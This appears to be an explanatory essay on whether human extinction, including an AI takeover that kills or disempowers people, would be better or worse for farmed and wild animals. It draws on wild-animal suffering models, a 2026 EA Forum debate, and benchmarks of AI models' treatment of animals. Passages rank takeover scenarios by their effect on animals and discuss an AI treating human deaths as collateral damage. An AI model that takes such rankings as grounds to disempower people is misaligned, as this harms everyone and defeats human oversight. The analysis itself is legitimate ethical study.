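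Weighting animals by neuron count, as the philosopher William MacAskill does in *What We Owe the Future*, changes the result far more. A chicken has about 200 million neurons and a person more than 80 billion, so 400 chickens would count as much as one person, and all farmed animals together would count for about a thirtieth as much as humanity. MacAskill noted that the total could still be negative if the suffering of chickens and fish were at least forty times as intense as average human happiness. Nobody knows how neurons relate to the intensity of feeling, so weighting by neurons is no better founded than the ranges it would replace. Defenders of the higher figures say that people who eat chickens are poor judges of how much a chicken's pain matters. Critics reply that researchers who choose to study the question tend to care about animals already. Both may be right, and plausible answers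 range from strongly negative to strongly positive.

The calculation leaves out wild animals. If people disappeared, every entry in the table would become zero, which is better than −0.31. But farming also replaces forests and grasslands with fields of maize and soy, which changes how many wild animals exist. If most wild animals' lives are bad, farming prevents some suffering as well as causing it, and counting that could reverse the sign again.

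Some critics of humanity don't weigh the harm people do against the good. Kidd discusses May alongside the philosopher David Cooper, whose *Animals and Misanthropy* describes failings such as greed, cruelty and mindlessness and shows how deeply they are embedded in human practices. For Cooper, it's enough that people inflict needless suffering, which human achievements such as music don't make any less wrong. He therefore doesn't need to decide how much moral weight a chicken has. But a judgement about how people behave doesn't settle whether the world would be better without them, and Cooper himself rejects the call for voluntary extinction as nihilistic and unrealistic.

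### Ending farming instead

Current Affairs' *Against Human Extinction* (2018) answered May's essay by asking why people shouldn't simply stop destroying the world. On the table's scale, a humanity that gave up farming animals would score +0.6, better than both the present and a world without people.

This reply is strongest against voluntary extinction. A movement that could persuade everyone to stop having children could surely persuade them to stop eating chickens, a much smaller sacrifice. The reply is weaker when nobody is choosing extinction, as with Crisp's asteroid, because the verdict then depends on how people will probably behave, and their record is poor. The number of land animals killed is growing about twice as fast as the human population. May points out that factory farms supply cheap meat to people who cannot afford any other kind, so closing them would also require policies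 against poverty. He thinks this is difficult but possible.

The person who opened the forum discussion *What is the argument against a Thanos-ing all humanity* (Thanos is a film villain who kills on a cosmic scale) feared that human technology might wipe out other animals too, and wondered whether getting rid of humans would be safest for them. One participant replied that it is absurd to protect animals from a man-made extinction by causing another, when people could work on reducing the danger instead. Another said that humans are other animals' only chance of escaping extreme suffering. No other species could treat a disease in wild deer or breed hens that suffer less.

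The value of humanity's chance to help wild animals depends on how willing people are to take it. Kidd wonders whether humanity should stay to repair some of the damage it has done, but admits that it is keener to cause damage than to repair it. People have bred animals for thousands of years, mostly in ways that harmed them, and have hardly begun to help wild ones. Still, a small chance of help could matter a great deal if the suffering in nature is vast and would otherwise go on for hundreds of millions of years.

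### Rights, welfare and citizenship

People who agree on how many animals are killed and how badly those animals live can still disagree about human extinction, because they hold different theories of what people owe to animals.

A total utilitarian who accepts the table would prefer a world without people to the present one, and would prefer a world where people don't farm animals to both. If she can't choose between the human futures, her verdict depends on how likely she thinks reform is. If the probability that people give up farming animals is p, the expected value of humanity's survival is 0.6p − 0.31(1 − p), which is above zero when p is greater than about 34 per cent. So, again leaving out wild animals, she should be glad that humanity survives if she thinks the chance of reform is 50 per cent, and sorry if she thinks it is 10 per cent. A strong negative utilitarian would prefer a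 world without people even after reform, since some human suffering would remain.

Rights theories like Regan's condemn animal farming most completely, but they also forbid killing humanity to end it, whatever the numbers. On these theories, farmers have inherent value just as pigs do. Killing all people to spare pigs would use people as means to the good of others, which is the same wrong that farming does to pigs. A rights theorist might accept that a bystander may use force to stop someone from torturing a dog, but human extinction would also kill infants, vegans and people too poor to buy meat, none of whom are attacking anyone. She has no such objection if people freely decide not to have children, because that violates nobody's rights. She doesn't have to call the resulting world better, though, since her theory is about how to treat individuals and doesn't rank worlds by how few wrongs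 they contain.

Some political theorists think the wrong lies in the terms on which people and animals live together. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that domesticated animals belong to the societies that bred them, and that people should treat them as fellow citizens. They argue that wild animals form their own communities, with a claim to their territory. On this view, factory farming is an injustice within a society, like slavery, and the remedy is to change the society. If people vanished, hens locked in sheds would starve, and dogs and dairy cows would lose the carers people have made them depend on. Wild animals would regain their land, but they could also regain it if people withdrew from it without dying out.

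## How do wild animals change the verdict?

If people disappeared, wild animals would spread into the land that farms and cities now cover, and there might well be more of them. Whether that would be good depends on how well they live, and several writers think that most wild animals experience more suffering than enjoyment. If they are right, and if people keep the number of wild animals down, human survival could be better for animals on balance, even with factory farms.

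### The number of wild animals

At least 10 trillion nonhuman vertebrates, and perhaps more than a quadrillion, are alive at any time, according to O'Brien (2024), a philosopher who argues that people concerned about the far future should take animals into account. Nearly all these vertebrates are wild. The lower figure is about 1,250 for every person and more than a hundred times the number of land animals people slaughter in a year. Bristlemouths, small deep-sea fish, may alone number in the quadrillions.

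Counting invertebrates raises the total enormously. The essay *Human extinction’s impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored* cites high estimates of about 10<sup>18</sup> sentient animals. These estimates exclude mites and nematodes (tiny worms), which might be far more numerous.

Wild animals are so numerous that they can outweigh the total for people and farmed animals, which came to −0.31 for each person on Earth. If every wild vertebrate has a salmon's welfare range of 0.056, then 1,250 of them have a combined range 70 times one person's. An average welfare of −0.01, on a scale from −1 to +1, would add −0.70 to the total. An average of +0.01 would add +0.70 and make the total positive, but nobody could measure so small a difference.

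### Why most wild lives may be bad

People who imagine life in the wild tend to think of tigers or elephants, or of a gazelle that has some good years before a lion catches it. Horta (2010), in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes*, argues that these examples are unrepresentative, because most animals are small and die before they grow up. The Spanish philosopher starts from a standard equation for the growth of a population:

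dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the number of animals, r is the rate at which they reproduce, and K is the largest number their environment can support. As N approaches K, the expression in brackets approaches zero and the population stops growing. From then on, an average of only two of each female's offspring reach adulthood, however many she produces.

Some species, such as elephants, have few young and invest heavily in each, which biologists call K-selection. Others, such as bullfrogs, which lay 6,000 to 20,000 eggs, have huge numbers of young and invest little in any of them, which is called r-selection. Horta grants that this division is a simplification, since many species combine the two strategies.

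If a bullfrog lays 10,000 eggs and only two of her offspring survive, many of the others die before they can feel anything, but some live just long enough to starve or be eaten. A tadpole that dies this way has had hardly any time to enjoy itself, and its death is probably painful, so Horta concludes that its life was bad overall. Most invertebrates and many fish and amphibians reproduce like this, so he infers that most sentient animals have bad lives and that nature contains far more suffering than happiness. For the second conclusion, he also has to assume that the few survivors don't enjoy themselves enough to make up for all the early deaths.

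The philosopher Catia Faria defends a similar view, and Tomasik (2015) concludes more cautiously that suffering "plausibly dominates happiness in nature". In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, Tomasik says that animals that live longer than about three years may be an exception. For the rest, he says he would give up several years of life to avoid the pain of an average death in the wild.

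### Ng's model and its correction

In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng tried to derive the same conclusion mathematically. In his model, animals that reproduce feel enjoyment and animals that fail to reproduce suffer. Both feelings use resources such as energy, and natural selection favours the greatest contrast between them that a fixed amount of resources allows. Ng concluded that total suffering would exceed total enjoyment, and called this the Buddhist Premise.

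Many later writers relied on this result, directly or indirectly, but the proof contained a mistake. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, corrected it and found that either suffering or enjoyment could predominate. If failure is very common, intense suffering at each failure uses up a large part of the budget, so natural selection should make that suffering milder.

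Their illustration assumes that feelings grow more slowly as an animal spends more resources on them. With n failures for every success, an average budget of M per animal, and resources C<sub>E</sub> spent on enjoyment and C<sub>S</sub> on suffering, natural selection maximizes

ln(1 + C<sub>E</sub>) + ln(1 + C<sub>S</sub>), subject to (C<sub>E</sub> + nC<sub>S</sub>)/(n + 1) = M.

With a scaling constant set to 1, the solution is 1 + C<sub>E</sub> = n(1 + C<sub>S</sub>), which means that success always feels more intense than failure when failures outnumber successes. If there are nine failures for every success and M is 1, the successful animal gets 2.3 units of enjoyment and the nine failures together suffer about 0.9, so there is more enjoyment than suffering. If M is 9, enjoyment is 3.9 and total suffering is 15.4. This fits Groff and Ng's suggestion that the balance may lean further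 towards suffering in animals with more intense experiences.

Nobody knows the value of M for a frog, so the corrected model does not settle whether suffering dominates. Groff wrote in a forum post about the paper that it may very well dominate, but does not have to. Tomasik replied that he had always considered the 1995 proof extremely weak evidence, and that it was better to watch animals and read about their lives, despite the risk of projecting human feelings onto them.

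In *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, Gloor (2026) thinks some people once trusted Ng's mathematics too much and worries that others will now put too much trust in its correction. He rejects the inference that natural selection must have softened any suffering that animals can hardly avoid. He thinks people should either stay uncertain or study the lives of representative animals.

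### Insects, short lives and adding up

Many of the animals with the most offspring have very simple nervous systems, and nobody can be sure that they feel anything. Horta accepts this, and he accepts that a life of a few seconds can contain only a limited amount of suffering. He answers both objections with a calculation about Atlantic cod in the Gulf of Maine, using figures he considers extremely cautious.

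He assumes a million cod and 2 million eggs from each, or 2 trillion eggs in all. He then gives each egg a one-in-ten chance of becoming a young fish, and each young fish a one-in-ten chance of being sentient. If those that are sentient suffer for only ten seconds before dying, the expected total is 200 billion seconds, or about 6,338 years of suffering, each time the cod reproduce. In a later Italian version of the paper, Horta revised his estimates because the originals seemed too moderate. (One of his assumptions is not cautious, since he has every cod laying eggs, including the males.)

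The calculation shows that tiny amounts of suffering can add up, but not that suffering outweighs happiness, because it leaves out the adults. A million adult cod together live a million years every year. If they are sentient and enjoy life on the whole, the young would have to suffer about 158 times as intensely as the adults enjoy themselves to outweigh that happiness. But if each sentient young fish suffered for an hour instead of ten seconds, the total would be about 2.3 million years, more than twice the time the adults live. Horta's conclusion may be right, but it depends on how long and how intensely young fish suffer, which nobody has measured.

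The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Most Animals Have Bad Lives* (2025) that an animal's life can be mostly pleasant and still be bad overall if its death is painful enough, just as ten minutes of torture can ruin a day. The post adds that an animal's struggle to stay alive doesn't prove its life is good, since natural selection would favour the struggle however miserable the animal was. One reader replied that we should expect insects to feel only mild pain, because they have little time to learn from it, and strong pleasure when they survive and breed. Gloor's warning applies here too, because the reader infers feelings from what natural selection ought to favour.

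Even if people knew exactly what each animal feels, they would still have to decide how to compare the feelings. *Can positive welfare counterbalance negative and can net welfare be assessed?* (2023), a Cambridge review of farm and other animal welfare, describes ways to estimate the balance of good and bad welfare in an individual animal, such as observing its behaviour, measuring hormones such as oxytocin, and testing what it will work to obtain. None of these methods can show how much pleasure in one fish makes up for agony in another. Tomasik thinks no amount of pleasure can make up for unbearable suffering, and he suspects that most disagreement about nature comes from values like this rather than from facts. For him, and for any strong negative utilitarian, it hardly matters whether the average wild life contains more happiness than suffering.

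The cod calculation doesn't help people who, like Ryder, refuse to add up suffering across individuals, because no single cod suffers for 6,338 years. They focus on whoever is worst off. If the most extreme suffering on Earth happens in factory farms and laboratories, human extinction may look good to them by default. *Human extinction's impact* raises this possibility but adds that people may underestimate how intense suffering in the wild can be.

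### Whether people reduce wild-animal suffering

If most wild lives are bad, having fewer of them is an improvement. By clearing forests, draining wetlands and spraying insecticides, people may have reduced suffering without intending to.

It is hard to tell whether humans have reduced the number of wild animals. A 2020 WWF report found that monitored vertebrate populations had fallen by an average of 68 per cent since 1970. But the report is about biodiversity, and O'Brien points out that the total number of animals could have stayed the same or even risen. Invading species can replace native ones, and many small animals can replace a few large ones. Fishing may even have increased the number of fish, according to *Human extinction's impact*. The most cited estimate in these debates is Tomasik's very cautious suggestion that humanity has reduced wild-animal numbers by 5 or 10 per cent.

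Suppose that people keep the number of wild vertebrates a tenth below what it would otherwise be, and that the animals' average welfare is −0.1. Using the same 1,250 vertebrates per person as before, the world as it is scores −7.0 for wild animals and −0.31 for people and farmed animals, for a total of −7.31. If people vanished, farming would end, but the wild animals' score would fall to −7.78. Human survival therefore gives the better total, even with factory farming. The verdict changes if average wild welfare is above about −0.04, because people then prevent too little wild suffering to make up for farming. All of these inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows how bad wild lives must be for the argument to work.

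Bentham's Bulldog (2025) defends the conclusion in *Long-Run Human Impact On Wild Animal Suffering*. He uses the long-run number of arthropods (insects, spiders, crustaceans and their relatives) as a measure of total suffering, since they make up nearly all animals. He thinks harsher conditions matter less than lower numbers, because populations tend to grow until their members are struggling to survive anyway. He cites studies that found insect populations had fallen by more than 75 per cent. But he asks whether they would recover and eventually exceed their old level, since small, fast-breeding species do best after mass extinctions and warm places have more insects than cold ones.

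His main evidence against a full recovery comes from fossils. After the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, plankton communities were unstable for 1.8 million years, and the number of species took about 10 million years to recover. After the Permian–Triassic extinction, he reports, no insects appear in the fossil record for 15 million years, though some must have survived. He also argues that less productive ecosystems support fewer arthropods, just as deserts support fewer than rainforests.

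Much of this evidence is about the variety of species, which can fall while the number of animals rises. He admits this, and also that biodiversity almost doubled after the end-Triassic extinction. Part of his comparison between ecosystems relies on rankings from ChatGPT, which he wasn't sure he could trust.

Assuming 10<sup>18</sup> insects and a 1 per cent reduction that lasts a million years, he calculates that humanity's activities so far might prevent 10<sup>22</sup> years of insect life. He also claims that each person might prevent 5 quadrillion insects, but his figures give only about 65 trillion, even if every insect lives just a week. He is about 65 per cent confident that people will reduce animal suffering in the long run. He is more confident that wild populations will stay lower for as long as civilization lasts, provided that people don't spread wildlife to other planets. Horta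 and Rozas (2024), in *Animals and Longtermism*, warn that indifference to animals could help expand wild-animal suffering in the future.

An earlier essay, *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, takes a similar view of people's effect on wildlife, although its purpose was to cast doubt on preventing extinction. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues wrote it in 2022 for a Training for Good challenge in which teams criticized an influential claim. They chose a 2018 essay by Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, which argued that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value.

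The team cites an estimate that invertebrate numbers may have fallen by 45 per cent in 40 years. Assuming a more cautious 10 per cent reduction from 10<sup>18</sup> insects, they calculate that each person prevents about 14 million insect-years every year. If invertebrates are excluded, they say, it is unclear whether people have reduced the number of animals, weighted by how sentient each is likely to be. Both essays start from the same 10<sup>18</sup> insects and the same 10 per cent reduction, so their agreement adds little evidence for either figure.

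### Takeovers that end nature and takeovers that spare it

Pilz and colleagues judge human extinction differently from the extinction of all life on Earth. They say that if most wild animals have bad lives and only people could ever improve them, a pandemic that killed only people would be a bad outcome. Asteroids or advanced weapons might destroy all life, which on a strongly suffering-focused view could be preferable to life continuing as it is.

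An AI disaster could either wipe out wild animals or leave them alive. A system that maximized its energy supply might eventually block out the Sun, which would end sentient life on Earth. According to *Human extinction's impact*, the scenarios that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes would also end all animal sentience. But an AI might kill or disempower people and then fail to keep itself running, leaving other animals alive. The essay reports finding no estimate of how many of the disasters that AI experts fear are of each kind.

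On the figures above, the total for life on Earth is now −7.31. A takeover that killed everything would raise it to zero, while one that killed only people would lower it to −7.78. Someone who believes that wild lives are mostly bad therefore has reason to rank the first takeover above human survival and the second below it, even though all people die in both. If average wild welfare were +0.1 instead, the present world would score +6.69, a world without people +7.78, and a dead planet zero, so the ranking would reverse.

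These totals leave out anything the AI creates and assume that no new species takes humanity's place. *Human extinction’s impact* points out that another intelligent animal might evolve and farm other animals, so humanity's disappearance might end farming only temporarily.

### Valuing species and ecosystems

Many environmental ethicists would rank a living planet above a dead one regardless of how its animals feel. Horta distinguishes several versions of this view. Paul Taylor finds value in every living thing, whether or not it can feel. For Aldo Leopold and J. Baird Callicott, ecosystems themselves have value, and Holmes Rolston also values biodiversity and natural history. On any of these views, an AI that stripped the Earth bare would cause an immense loss, even if doing so ended all suffering. An AI that killed people but spared the forests would do far less damage to what these ethicists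 value in nature, and some of what was already damaged would recover once farming and building stopped.

This ranking doesn't commit them to wanting people gone. Horta mentions the Finnish writer Pentti Linkola, who defended mass killing for the sake of the environment, but says that most defenders of such views drop their principles when human interests are at stake. He calls this speciesist, meaning that it unfairly favours humans over other animals. A defender could answer, without inconsistency, that people also have value, or have rights that forbid killing them. People might also protect species from natural extinction if they survived long enough, which O'Brien reports as one of Ord's reasons for hope. O'Brien objects that duties to species are not duties to the individual animals in them, and that preserving a species whose members mostly suffer could do great harm.

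For someone who adds up the happiness and suffering of animals, the verdict on losing humanity depends on how wild animals live and whether they survive. The table covers only life on Earth.

| | Humans are gone and nature survives | Humans are gone and animal life is destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Wild lives are mostly good | Better for animals than human survival, since farming ends and wildlife may increase | The worst outcome for animals, since all the good lives are lost |
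| Wild lives are mostly bad | Worse than human survival if wildlife increases enough to outweigh the end of farming | The best outcome for animals, since all their suffering ends |

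## What would happen to animals if humans stayed in control?

The totals so far are based on the assumption that a surviving humanity would go on much as it does now, with the same farms and slightly fewer wild animals than there would be without humans. People who controlled advanced AI would probably change both. They might feed themselves without killing animals or farm animals more cheaply than ever, and they might relieve suffering in nature or spread wildlife to other planets.

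### The debate of March 2026

From 23 to 29 March 2026, members of the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, debated the statement "If AGI [artificial general intelligence] goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals". They marked how far they agreed on a slider, and many explained why in a comment.

Toby Tremlett, who organised the poll, left AGI undefined in *AGI & Animals* (2026) because he expected members to disagree about how much it would transform the world. He also let them decide what "goes well" means, and accepted that it might cover a future in which kinder machines replace people. "Animals" meant non-human animals and left out most questions about digital minds. He defined "probably" as a 70 per cent chance, so Michael Dickens, who had put the chance that AGI would go well for animals at about 70 per cent, wondered whether he should vote in the exact middle.

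Participants' answers depended on what they meant by AGI "going well". Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at Wild Animal Initiative, which studies the welfare of animals in nature, counted any future in which people are at least as well off as they are now. For animals, he required more good experience than bad, and a clearly better balance than today's. He put the chance that a future meeting the first standard would also meet the second at about 30 per cent. Alistair Stewart, of the Center for Reducing Suffering, thought that AGI goes well for people only if they keep and develop their moral wisdom, and that people who did so would abolish animal exploitation and help wild animals. He therefore agreed that AGI would go well for animals if it went well for people, but he thought it unlikely to go well for people in this sense. Another participant asked only whether animals would be better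 off than if they were extinct, and answered "probably yes".

The final vote leaned towards disagreement. Steven Rouk saw a slight majority on that side, with one cluster of votes around "mostly disagree", another around "slightly agree" and a large gap around "mostly agree". In *AGI & Animals Symposium (Thursday 5-7pm UK)*, Tremlett (2026) had Anthropic's AI model Claude write a midweek summary of the arguments, and Claude also found that the comments leaned towards disagreement.

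Not everyone who voted against the statement was pessimistic. Jim Buhler placed himself at 0 per cent agreement, but he doesn't believe the opposite either. He thinks each side has many considerations, any one of which could reverse the answer, and that people's judgments about how to weigh them are probably no better than chance. The midweek summary listed others near zero for similar reasons. The voters had also chosen to spend a week on the question, so the result is weak evidence of what AI researchers or animal advocates in general expect.

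### Cheaper meat, with or without animals

Pessimists mostly argue from history. Over the past century people have become richer, healthier and better fed, but the same technology and economic growth also produced factory farming. Erich Grunewald, who is more hopeful, accepts this. He thinks human values have also improved, since people probably treat pets and working animals better than they used to, but that cheaper and crueller ways of producing meat have outweighed the improvement.

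AI could intensify factory farming further. Federica Monte, another participant in Tremlett's thread, described how farmers might use it to detect disease and stress early enough to crowd animals more tightly without losing them. Breeders might produce animals that feel distress but don't show it, and automated farms might hold trillions of fish or insects. All of this could happen without a disaster. According to *Reflections on AI Safety vs. AI x Animals without a clear conclusion*, people who work on AI safety pay little attention to futures that are "kind of alright" for humans, even though more efficient factory farms could become entrenched in those futures.

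The optimistic reply is that animals are an inefficient way to make meat, because a chicken also has to grow feathers, bones and a brain. Grunewald expects that farmers can't make animal meat much cheaper, tastier or more convenient, but that substitutes can still improve a lot. At some point, people would give up almost nothing by acting on their kinder values. He draws a comparison with the industrial revolution, which probably made many people worse off before it made them better off.

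In *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, Lizka and Ben West (2025) also expect some technology, perhaps one that nobody has thought of yet, to displace farmed animals as the tractor displaced the ox and the telegraph displaced the messenger pigeon. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* argues that factory farming is very unlikely to persist into the far future, because people will probably be able to grow delicious meat without using any creature that can feel.

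Hannah McKay, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, is less confident about cultivated meat, meaning meat grown from animal cells. Even if AGI solved the technical problems, regulators would still have to approve the meat, politicians would have to keep it legal, and shoppers would have to want it. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of success (an invented figure), the chance of all three would be about 34 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). But that is the chance for a single attempt, and a technology that keeps getting cheaper will get many attempts.

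Laws could also keep animal farming going after demand for it had gone. Lizka and Ben West point out that the United States Department of Agriculture buys surplus farm produce, so raising animals can bring in money even when nobody wants the meat. An international agreement protecting "historical practices" might have the same effect, and could last a very long time if AI systems enforced it.

The optimists seem to have the stronger argument about the coming centuries, because none of the pessimists explained why whole animals would remain the cheapest source of meat. The optimists have less reason for confidence about the next few decades. Even at today's rate of slaughter, almost 900 billion more land animals would be killed in each decade of delay.

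### Buhler's point about credit

One participant listed cultivated meat replacing farmed animals as a benefit of AGI. Buhler objected that this was only the absence of a harm. He expects that if nobody worked on AI safety, a misaligned AI would take over, kill or disempower people, and so probably end animal farming. Safety work keeps people in charge, and animal farming exists only because they are in charge, so he thinks safety work shouldn't be credited if people later give up animal farming.

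Suppose, with invented numbers, that farms cause 10 units of suffering a year. If people stay in control and abolish farming after 50 years, farmed animals suffer 500 units. If an AI kills everybody at the start, they suffer none. Abolishing farming sooner would reduce the 500 units, but human control could be better for farmed animals than the takeover only if people went on to raise animals that have good lives.

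The answer depends on which futures are compared. Tristan Katz compared a future with AGI to a continuation of today's world, in which people gradually care more about animals. Compared with that world, an AGI that ended farming early would spare animals that would otherwise have suffered, and would deserve the credit. Buhler asks whether preventing a takeover helps animals. One can consistently believe, with Dickens, that animals will probably do well in a human-controlled future and, with Buhler, that this is no reason to think they would do worse after a takeover. Buhler's argument also assumes that a takeover would end farming and would not replace it with something worse.

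Any advantage of human control for animals would have to come mainly from helping wild ones. Buhler doubts that people can count on this, because few may ever want to interfere with nature on a large scale, and those who try may do harm. He adds that the number of wild animals matters less than how much people could do for them. A takeover might solve the whole problem of animal farming, while even a very successful humanity might relieve only a small part of the suffering in nature.

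In the figures used in the previous section, farmed animals scored −0.91 and wild vertebrates −7.0 for each person on Earth. On those figures, relieving 13 per cent of wild vertebrates' suffering would make up for farms as large as today's. But most wild vertebrates are fish in the sea, and people don't yet know how to help even a tiny fraction of them.

Grunewald thinks people are currently "quite at a loss" about how to help wild animals, but that superintelligence could help a lot. Stewart observed that most people feel at least a little sad when they watch hyenas eat a baby gazelle alive. If AI were powerful enough, Stewart suggested, people could tell it to prevent this while keeping nature beautiful and complex, and it would work out how. Stewart admitted that this might be naive.

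A participant who posts as Jo_ and works in animal welfare doubts that good intentions would make much difference. He believes that the total welfare of animals has so far depended mainly on how people use land, and not at all on how kindly people felt towards animals. Kind people might preserve huge populations of animals that live badly, while people who dislike wildlife might prevent a great deal of suffering by leaving it little room. This fits the argument that people have already reduced insect suffering without meaning to. It's less clear that the pattern would hold for people with far more power over nature, who could get what they wanted with fewer side effects.

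### Locking in present values

Optimists draw some hope from history that people will come to care more about animals, but that takes time. Powerful AI might make value lock-in possible, where one set of values is fixed for a very long time. A government or company could build today's attitudes into systems that nobody can later change.

Peter Wildeford read the debate statement in two ways. On a causal reading, it means that whatever makes AGI go well for people will also make it go well for animals. He doubted this because he expected developers to align AGI mainly by having it imitate human values of about 2025, and he saw no reason why it should then develop a better philosophy by itself. On the other reading, the statement is about what the world would probably be like if things had gone well for people by any route. That world would probably be rich, technologically advanced and perhaps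 largely digital, and factory farming may not suit such an economy. Wildeford hedged between the two readings and voted near the middle.

Eckerström Liedholm's low estimate comes mostly from the first kind of reasoning. He thinks that if AGI goes well for people, the most likely reason is that developers have aligned it with something close to the values of an average person today. That person tolerates factory farming and gives hardly any thought to wild animals. Surveys find some concern for animals, but people's behaviour suggests it is weak, especially for rats, flies and other creatures they find hard to like. If developers count an AI as aligned when it shares most people's values, they are aiming for an AI that is indifferent to animals. He also thinks animals will do worse the sooner AGI arrives, because people will have had less time to change their minds.

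A mild concern for animals may not protect them from harm that happens out of sight. One participant imagined dog lovers asking AI to copy their dead dogs' minds so they could keep them as a phone app. To perfect the app, the AI might test it on 100,000 copied dogs, some of which would suffer terribly and have no voice or body to show it.

Others hope that advanced AI will improve on the values it starts with. In one version, called coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Katz treated this as one of several possibilities. AGI might help people make better decisions, which would be very good for animals. Or it might replace human decision-making, and then either reason its way to more consistent values or lock in the present ones. He thought replacement was the most likely and its two versions about equally likely,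 yet he put the chance of a good outcome for animals at only 20 per cent. These estimates imply a chance of at least half, so he must have had some further worry. He added that he wouldn't accept a 20 per cent chance of winning everything against an 80 per cent chance of losing everything, and that he didn't want readers to think effective altruists considered this a bet worth taking.

Dickens's estimate also depends on how AI is aligned. According to the summary Tremlett posted, Dickens gave animals roughly even odds under current alignment methods and considered coherent extrapolated volition more promising. Eckerström Liedholm notes that nobody can implement that proposal at present, and that it may never be workable.

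Aidan Kankyoku, an animal advocate, agreed with Dickens's 70 per cent estimate. He thought animal advocates should ask whether they can trust ordinary alignment work to take care of animals or need to do something extra. He considered a 30 per cent chance of disaster for animals far too high to ignore, just as people who work on AI safety would never ignore the same risk to humans. If AGI also had only a 70 per cent chance of going well for people, the chance of a future that was good for both would be 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent.

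Timing is a further reason for urgency. AI systems may one day take over the work of training better AI systems. According to Anima International's *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare*, that may be the last chance to influence how animals fare in the far future, because each generation of AI would shape the character of the next. (Anima International is an animal advocacy organisation.)

Lizka and Ben West are more sceptical. Developers may train future systems by different methods, or undo any change that customers dislike. An AI's values may also matter less than the pressures on it, as with farmers today, because those who care about their hens still have to compete with those who don't.

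Building concern for animals into AI has dangers too. Eckerström Liedholm warns that an AI that simply added up welfare might give tiny sea creatures more total weight than everyone else, and treat the death of all humans as minor collateral damage. He prefers that AI companies give their models a general reason to consider animals, and advises against rigid rules, such as a ban on helping to plan any meal that contains meat.

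### How current AI systems treat animals

The attitudes of present AI systems toward animals would matter if developers locked them in. Results from studies of these attitudes so far depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions.

*Speciesism in AI* (2025) describes a set of statements that disparage animals or excuse harming them, most of them about animals raised for meat. Researchers asked models from six families, including OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's, whether each statement was speciesist. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models wrote freely, they tended to justify harm to farmed animals but refused to justify harm to other animals.

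Brazilek and her co-authors tested whether AI models would spare animals when doing so used fuel. In their game, a model drives two tractors harvesting corn. When an animal blocks the way, the model can drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually takes 2 units from a supply of about 200. Every model almost always avoided rocks, which damage the tractor, so they understood the controls. Each model played under two sets of instructions. One listed morality among the things the crew would be scored on, without mentioning animals, and the other left morality out.

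| Model | Animals driven over, with morality in the instructions | Animals driven over, without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100.0% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Under the first set of instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that a moral agent would not run over a pig, but under the second it described the same pig as an obstacle it could flatten without loss. Four lines about how the tractor works, which didn't mention animals, were enough to weaken even the moral instruction, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from about 4 per cent to 39 per cent.

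All nine models in the study killed wild animals more often than farm animals, by margins of 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points, and every model ran over boars more often than pigs. Models show the opposite pattern in what they write. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models spared farm animals partly because they were someone's property. If so, the result supports Eckerström Liedholm's fear about wild animals, which belong to nobody. But the study used a game, and a model may behave differently with a real tractor.

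*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) reports a second test, in which ten models booked outings for customers who never mentioned animals. Each of the 13 scenarios offered six to eight choices, such as a bullfight or a flamenco show in Seville. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided animal exploitation 64.7 per cent of the time, about the same as choosing at random (65 per cent), and the worst two did so only 19 per cent of the time. The models avoided a marine park in Orlando 1 per cent of the time and camel rides in Morocco 2 per cent, but they avoided a swim with dolphins in Hawaii 83 per cent of the time.

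The researchers deliberately made the harmful outing the closest match to each customer's request, so the low scores partly reflect models following those requests. Scores rose by 17 to 77 points when the instructions described the travel company as one that cares about people, animals and places.

In both tests, the models could take animals into account but mostly did so only when their instructions gave them a reason. An obedient AI of this kind would leave animals dependent on the people giving the orders. Tremlett still prefers AI that accepts correction from people, because he thinks present values are probably wrong and wants time to improve them. Stewart worries that whoever controlled such an AI might use it to prevent better values from ever being considered.

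AI developers and policymakers have rarely mentioned animals in their published guidelines. Eckerström Liedholm cites a review of about 70 ethical guidelines and policy documents on AI, of which only two mentioned animal welfare. Another review, of about 70 courses on the ethics of AI and computing, found none that discussed how AI affects animals, though one dealt with wildlife preservation.

Since then, Anthropic has added a line to the published constitution that sets out how its Claude models should behave. The line includes the welfare of animals and other sentient beings among the things Claude should weigh when values conflict. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also names non-human welfare as a systemic risk, according to Brazilek and colleagues' travel study.

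It is uncertain whether the line in the constitution changed anything. Kankyoku noticed that Claude's scores had jumped on the Animal Harm Benchmark, a test of reasoning about animals. He first credited the new line, then decided that the more likely cause was Anthropic's general practice of teaching its models values, while most other companies focus on training theirs to follow instructions. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) notes that researchers have since renamed the benchmark ANIMA. The version in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) has 26 questions covering 13 ethical dimensions.

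### Farms and ecosystems on other planets

The largest numbers of future animals might live away from Earth. Kankyoku thought settlers would be more likely to bring factory farms than wild nature. Several others disagreed. A spaceship or a base on Mars has to produce food very efficiently, and one participant doubted that anyone would bring a thousand cows to make cheese. Katz added that people able to reach other galaxies would surely have found good substitutes for meat.

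Wild animals are harder to rule out. Settlers who wanted breathable air and a landscape to enjoy might terraform a planet, altering it so that life from Earth could survive there, and they would probably bring at least some animals. Lizka and Ben West expect most animals in a world transformed by AI to exist because people are attached to them or to nature, so they think advocates trying to influence that world should focus on wild animals.

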